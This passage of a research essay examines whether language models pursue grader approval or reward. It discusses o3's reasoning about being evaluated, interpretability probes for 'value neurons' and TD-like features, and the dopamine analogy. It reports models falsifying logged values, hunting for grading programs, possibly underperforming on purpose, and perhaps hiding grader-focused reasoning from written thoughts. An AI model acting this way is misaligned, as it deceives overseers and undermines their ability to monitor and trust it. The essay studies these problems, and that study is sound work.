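A model might pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, and their test can't distinguish them, because in either case the model does what it believes the grader rewards. Once the grader lost its power over the model, only a model that pursued approval for its own sake would still have a reason to please the grader. Testing for this difference would require convincing the model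 that its score had no consequences, which is hard if it suspects it is being tested.

### Reasoning about graders

Models sometimes discuss their graders in the reasoning they write before answering. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of how this changed during the same o3 training run. They call it *metagaming*, after tabletop gamers who use knowledge from outside the story to decide what their characters do. The term covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario in the prompt, whether or not the model's guesses are right.

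Metagaming became more common as training went on, in tests of both alignment and ability. In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said its alignment might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a log-falsification task where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it.

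Incentives affected how much the model reasoned in this way. In one task, when the prompt said that scoring above a threshold would prevent the model's deployment, its talk of being evaluated increased over training. When the prompt said that scoring *below* the threshold would prevent deployment, it did not. A fixed verbal habit, like the goblins, should have appeared in both versions.

Safety training had very different effects on different tasks:

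| Task | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Answer honestly when high scores bring restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Report log values that break a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The last row may show a success, or the model may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In their tests of two o3 checkpoints, 30–32% of transcripts contained reasoning about a grader, but the model's final action was aimed at one in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without any written reasoning about the grader.

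Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its internal coding tool, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample.

### What the reasoning means

Critics object that the definition of metagaming depends on the intentions of whoever set the task, which the model can't see. Someone who sets a programming task may think the model shouldn't consider the grading, or may expect any competent programmer to think about hidden tests. The prompt can be the same in both cases, so the same thought would be metagaming in one and ordinary diligence in the other. To find out which it is, the model has to think about who wrote the prompt and why, and that already counts as stepping outside the scenario.

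The objection is a good reason to distrust the absolute rates, because a language model decided which responses counted, and a different judge might have decided differently. It casts less doubt on the increase over training, which came from comparing checkpoints on the same tasks. Some cases are also clear under any standard, such as when a model behaves well for a poor reason, following a rule only because a monitor might catch a violation.

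Readers also disagree about why the late o3 checkpoint reasoned this way. Some thought it was only trying to get a high score on the task in front of it, which they found reassuring because such a model has no long-term plans to hide. Others reply that a model with long-term plans would also think about its score, so the transcripts can't rule out such plans. The transcripts are often too unclear to support either reading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that they couldn't tell from the reasoning why the model took misaligned actions. They found no sign of a malicious persona, and the model rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this part of its training.

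A third explanation is that the model is responding to signs that it is being evaluated. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and change their behaviour to suit. Language models are trained on text about evaluations, so a prompt that resembles one may lead a model to reason about what the evaluators are looking for. If that reasoning tends to earn reward, training makes it more common, even if the model has no goal that the reasoning serves.

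This explanation predicts that the reasoning should fade when nothing in the prompt suggests an evaluation. The low rates in ordinary use fit that prediction, but they come from different models with different training and count only what the models wrote down. Højmark and colleagues' method would be a better test because it measures what a model does. They describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and so far they have measured it on programming tasks, where models have often had graders. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the late o3 checkpoint on documents about some feature of everyday writing, such as whether to use bullet points, and then give them ordinary requests that mention no tests or scores. If the grader gap disappeared, the model's pursuit of a grader's approval would probably depend on cues that it was being graded. A large remaining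 gap would mean that the model pursued this approval even when nobody had mentioned a grader.

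## Can reward information be found inside the network?

A model's internal representation of a grader can affect its behavior without appearing in its written output. Researchers have therefore looked at the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to an output. Some of these numbers rise and fall with the chance of success, but the network doesn't necessarily use them.

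Some agents have a value estimate because a designer built one in, such as PPO's extra value network, called a *critic*. In other cases, a researcher trains a *probe*, a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations while the network stays unchanged. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the quantity is *decodable*. To show that the network *uses* the information, a researcher has to alter that information and see the behaviour change to match.

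A policy for the five-cell corridor can contain decodable values that it doesn't use. Its input is the agent's cell, so a probe can recover the optimal values by learning one number per cell. But the best policy steps right in every cell, which a network could do while ignoring its input.

A trained policy might not use its critic to choose actions. In PPO, the critic affects the policy only through training, so an engineer can delete it from a finished agent without changing how the policy acts. Go programs that search ahead, however, use their value estimates when choosing a move.

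### What game-playing agents add

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent shows why a critic is poor evidence of what a policy pursues. The policy ran right while the critic associated reward with a location, and during training, running right took the agent to that location. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted its behaviour correctly throughout training, but for the wrong reason.

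Games make such mistakes easier to find because researchers can change one thing at a time, as Michaud and colleagues did when they deleted the goal from an image. It's much harder to change only a language model's chance of solving a problem, since a harder problem usually also differs in wording, length and subject matter.

In small enough tasks, researchers can also calculate what the network ought to represent, but a probe can still miss important differences between networks. In Wu, Wang and Yao's experiment, a probe for the evidence would have found nearly the same thing in the networks that planned ahead as in those that looked only one step ahead.

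### The comparison with dopamine

Researchers found something like a TD error in brains before they looked for one in language models. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) used the TD algorithm to explain recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that had long been linked to reward. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on, and then received a reward. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the reward. If an expected drop of juice didn't arrive, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

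The TD error follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discount. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the expected return from 0 to 1, producing an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The most striking evidence is the dip, which came more than a second after the light, when nothing was happening. A neuron that only responded to pleasant events would have had nothing to respond to. To reproduce the timing, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain keeps a separate record of the light for each later moment, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how. They also cite experiments that altered the signal itself. Rats press a bar to stimulate the pathways associated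 with these neurons, and animals given dopamine-blocking drugs learn more slowly to press a bar for food.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank this idea among the most influential in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* treats brief bursts of dopamine as TD errors. But *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region that receives input from dopamine neurons, fits a different error better. That error compares the outcome with a prediction based only on the current stimulus, leaving out whatever else the animal has learned to expect. Other work in rats and humans suggests that dopamine also carries information about features of a reward unrelated to its value.

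Data on how animals learn predictions inspired the TD algorithm, which also makes the resemblance less surprising.

### A TD-like feature in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B while it played a small game described in its prompt. In each round, the model first chose left or right, which took it to one of two states but earned no reward. It then chose again and received a reward. Each game had 30 rounds, and the moves in the first seven were random. The model often found the best moves. A *Q-learning* program, which learns action values from TD errors, fitted the model's choices better than a program that considered only immediate rewards.

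The researchers then trained *sparse autoencoders* on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features and is penalised for having many features active at once, in the hope that each feature will represent one thing. In block 34 of the model's 80, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning program's TD error. Setting that feature to zero made the model play worse and less like the program, while zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation didn't make its play less like the program's.

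A correlation of 0.58 means that the TD error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Choosing the best match from all the features in all the blocks also makes a high correlation by chance more likely. The effect of removing the feature is stronger evidence, but the comparison feature, which had almost no correlation, may have hardly ever been active, in which case removing it would have had little effect anyway. A feature that was equally active but unrelated to TD errors would have been a better control.

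Demircan and colleagues found similar features in a task that had no rewards. Llama read a random walk between named points and had to predict the next point. The best feature correlated at 0.60 with the TD errors of a program that learns which points tend to follow which. Setting that feature to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. (Each point had at least four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about 25% of the time.) A TD-like feature can therefore exist without representing reward.

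Even in the game, the rewards were numbers in a prompt. They played no part in training the model, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model had any motive to maximise them beyond its instructions to do so.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for estimates of the model's own success. They count a correct final answer as a reward of 1, so the value of an unfinished answer is the chance that the model will complete it correctly. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Value neurons* help predict this chance of success, and *dopamine neurons* help predict how each step changes it.

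To explain why a policy might contain value estimates, Xu and colleagues give a formula for an idealised policy:

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here Q is the value of an action, V is the value of the state and τ sets how random the policy is. They offer this as motivation, not proof. But the formula shows how a policy could work without V, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between Q and V. Adding 5 to both doesn't change the probabilities, just as potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy in the corridor.

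Their value probe is a small network that reads the hidden state after each token and outputs an estimate Vₜ. Training minimises the sum of the squared TD errors over a response of T tokens:

L = E[ Σₜ (γVₜ − Vₜ₋₁)² + (r − V_T)² ]

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is 0.99999. Xu and colleagues argue that comparing neighbouring steps makes the probe follow the reasoning, whereas a probe trained directly on the outcome could rely on fixed features of the question.

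The loss as written doesn't guarantee that a probe's estimate will change at the step that decides the outcome. Suppose a model solves a question half the time, and one step in the middle determines whether it succeeds. A probe that outputs 0.5 until the end has a single error of 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. A probe that jumps to 1 or 0 at the decisive step also has a single error of 0.5, so its loss is the same. Ordinary TD learning would favour the second probe, because it treats each later estimate as a fixed target for the earlier one.

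The probe's *AUC* is the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the models had written anything, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.73 across four models and two sets of questions. At the end of the response it was mostly above 0.8, which suggests that the probe picks up something from the reasoning, although the two tests used different problems.

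The researchers then ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, and removed the lowest-ranked. The AUC hardly fell even when they had removed 99% of them (in Qwen2.5-7B, this leaves about 36 of the 3,584 coordinates in a layer). So a few coordinates are enough for the probe, but others might carry the same information. Training a new probe on a random 1% of the coordinates would test this. If it did just as well, the information would be widespread, and the "sparse subsystem" would only be the part that the first probe happened to use.

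The TD-error probe needed a different kind of label. At each paragraph break, the researchers had the model finish the answer several times and recorded the share that were correct. They used the change in this share from one break to the next as the TD error. For example, if four of eight continuations are correct at one break and seven of eight at the next, the TD error is +0.375.

To focus on steps that mattered, they trained and tested only on paragraphs with a change of more than 0.3 in either direction, so the results don't describe ordinary paragraphs. The filter also lets in noise. With eight continuations at each break, a model whose true chance stays at 50% would still appear to change by more than 0.3 about 21% of the time.

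For a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured errors averaged 0.281 over all layers with the best of four cut-offs, and 0.152 with a cut-off of 0.1. The paper also plots coordinate 1517 in layer 5, which peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The plots show only a handful of answers.

The probe was more impressive when used to guide the model's writing. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates, and a search program kept the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each one was to be correct. This is good evidence that the activations hold useful information about progress, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information, because the search program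 chose the candidates.

### Removing the value neurons

To find out whether the model depends on the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and tested Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo on MATH-500. The unaltered model scored 75.2%. For comparison, they removed the same number of coordinates chosen at random, chosen by a probe for the next token, or chosen by Wanda, a published method for deciding which parts of a network matter least:

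| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Ranked highest by Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but comparing them with random ones is a weak test of whether they estimate reward. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of "keystone neurons" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose removal makes the model collapse, while removing random neurons or those with the largest parameters does much less damage. A network can have a few parts that almost everything depends on, so a large difference in effect between chosen and random coordinates doesn't show what the chosen ones do.

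In the next-token column, removing the coordinates that the next-token probe used had no harmful effect, which is odd because predicting the next token is what a language model does. A probe's weights are therefore an unreliable guide to what the network uses, and this applies to the value probe too.

Xu and colleagues' best evidence that the value neurons are specific to reasoning comes from a test on questions that only require recalling a fact. Removing the value neurons lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, but raised it from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and lowered it from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. But they ran this test only in layer 2, where removing the value neurons did the least damage to mathematics. In layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%, the model may have lost the ability to write coherent text.

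Even in layer 2, the length of the answers could explain the difference. Suppose the damage adds a 0.2% chance, at each token, of an error that ruins the answer. A 400-token solution would then avoid such an error 45% of the time (0.998⁴⁰⁰), and a five-token answer 99% of the time. Asking the damaged model to copy a long passage would help distinguish a loss of reasoning from a general loss of reliability.

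Setting a coordinate to zero can also disrupt the network by itself if the coordinate is never near zero in normal use. Replacing it with its average, or with its value on a different question, is less disruptive. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* includes a test that replaces the keystone neurons' activations with averages.

The researchers themselves name two further problems. One is that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Language models have a few of these, and *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that they reappeared even when small models had a separate, protected channel for their answers. Removing such a coordinate could disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to reward. When Xu and colleagues zeroed these coordinates, accuracy stayed at 76.0%, which counts against this explanation, but again only in layer 2.

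The other problem is that a probe trained on new answers to the same questions might pick out different coordinates. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found similar instability when it ranked neurons by how much they contributed to a model repeating itself. The top 100 neurons for two runs on the same prompt overlapped by only about 10% in one model and 20% in another. The paper also found that the layer with the strongest signal wasn't the best place to intervene.

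Value neurons look more stable than that. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of coordinates for Qwen-2.5-7B with the top 1% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two sets had about 44% of their members in common (a Jaccard index of 0.283), compared with about 1% expected by chance. The paper lists a single random seed for training the probes, so they may have started from the same weights, which could produce some overlap. But the value and next-token probes overlapped hardly more than chance, so this effect is probably small.

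The paper is inconsistent about how strong its evidence is. It calls the interventions preliminary and says the value neurons "might be" specific to reward, but then concludes that the experiments confirm that they are. The cautious claim is the right one. The paper also credits Nell Watson with an independent, preregistered replication but doesn't give its results.

### Has the probe learned the task?

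A probe is trained on labelled examples, so its success may come from that training. Mao and colleagues trace this concern to Hewitt and Liang, who asked in 2019 whether a successful probe reveals something in the representation or has "just learned the task".

Suppose a model solves 90% of algebra problems and 50% of geometry problems, and a test has equal numbers of both. The hidden state will contain the topic, since the model has just read the question. A probe can learn from the labels that the model fails more often on geometry, and this alone gives an AUC of 0.74. That is higher than any AUC Xu and colleagues report for the start of a response, even though the model in this example may have no estimate of its own success.

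Question length is a real example of this. It predicted success with an average AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the value neurons. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, it did better than the value neurons on both MATH-500 (0.77 against 0.71) and ARC, a set of science questions (0.65 against 0.63). The comparison also favored the value neurons, because the researchers used whichever degree of pruning gave the best AUC.

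Several controls can narrow this down:

- Train the same probe on shuffled labels. For a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the value probe has about 3.7 million weights, and 80% of MATH-500 is only 400 questions, so it could easily memorise its training data. Testing on new questions, as Xu and colleagues did, also guards against this.
- Measure what the activations add to a simple baseline. Mao and colleagues describe this as *conditional probing*. Here it would mean giving one probe the question's length and topic, giving another the activations as well, and comparing the two.
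- Train the probe on a different model's activations. If they predict the first model's success equally well, the probe is probably reading the difficulty of the question.
- Compare several attempts at the same question. Length, topic and difficulty are then identical, so a probe that can tell, halfway through, which attempts will succeed must be using something about the attempts.

Training with random rewards also avoids the problem, but it measures what a model can become with more training rather than what its activations represent now.

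None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers would have to change the estimate without breaking anything else. If the model uses the estimate, raising it partway through a bad line of reasoning should make the model persist with that line for longer, and lowering it during a good one should make the model go back and check its work more often. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the value neurons as a next step. This would be a much better test than removing them, because researchers could look for a particular change in behaviour and not only a worse score.

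### Predicting success and valuing it

If the probe passed all of these tests, the model would have an estimate of whether its answer will be correct and would act on that estimate. It still might not want to be correct, just as a weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting it.

A model that was trying to fail would also need to estimate whether its answer was right, so that it could reliably get questions wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests of o3, high scores brought restrictions, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. A probe for correctness might therefore work equally well on an honest model and on one that was deliberately underperforming, although they would use the information in opposite ways.

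The value neurons also seem to exist before reinforcement learning. Two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning each share about as many value neurons with the original model as they share with each other. If the model had these neurons before anyone rewarded it for correct answers, their presence can't show that rewards gave it a desire for correctness.

The word "reward" in the paper's title comes from how Xu and colleagues labelled answers, as correct or wrong. They could as reasonably have called their coordinates "difficulty neurons" or "confidence neurons". To test whether a model tracks reward in particular, researchers need cases where reward and correctness differ, such as programming tasks with a faulty test that only wrong code can pass. In these cases, the model's estimate that its code is right should fall as its estimate that the code will pass rises, and steering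 each estimate separately would show which one guides what it writes. Højmark and colleagues' method could check the result, since it changes a model's beliefs about its grader from the outside.

Even for animals, finding the reward signal may not reveal what they are pursuing. In most reinforcement learning theory, the number that drives learning is also the quantity that the ideal agent maximises. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that in natural agents these are separate. On his account, a reward signal is evidence about how valuable something is, much as light on the retina is evidence about an object's distance. The mind uses the light to judge distance, but the judgement is about the distance, not the light. An artificially produced reward would then be like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know what causes it. The dopamine recordings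 don't settle this philosophical proposal, because a neuron that encodes TD errors would behave the same way whether the animal was pursuing the signal or what the signal is evidence of.
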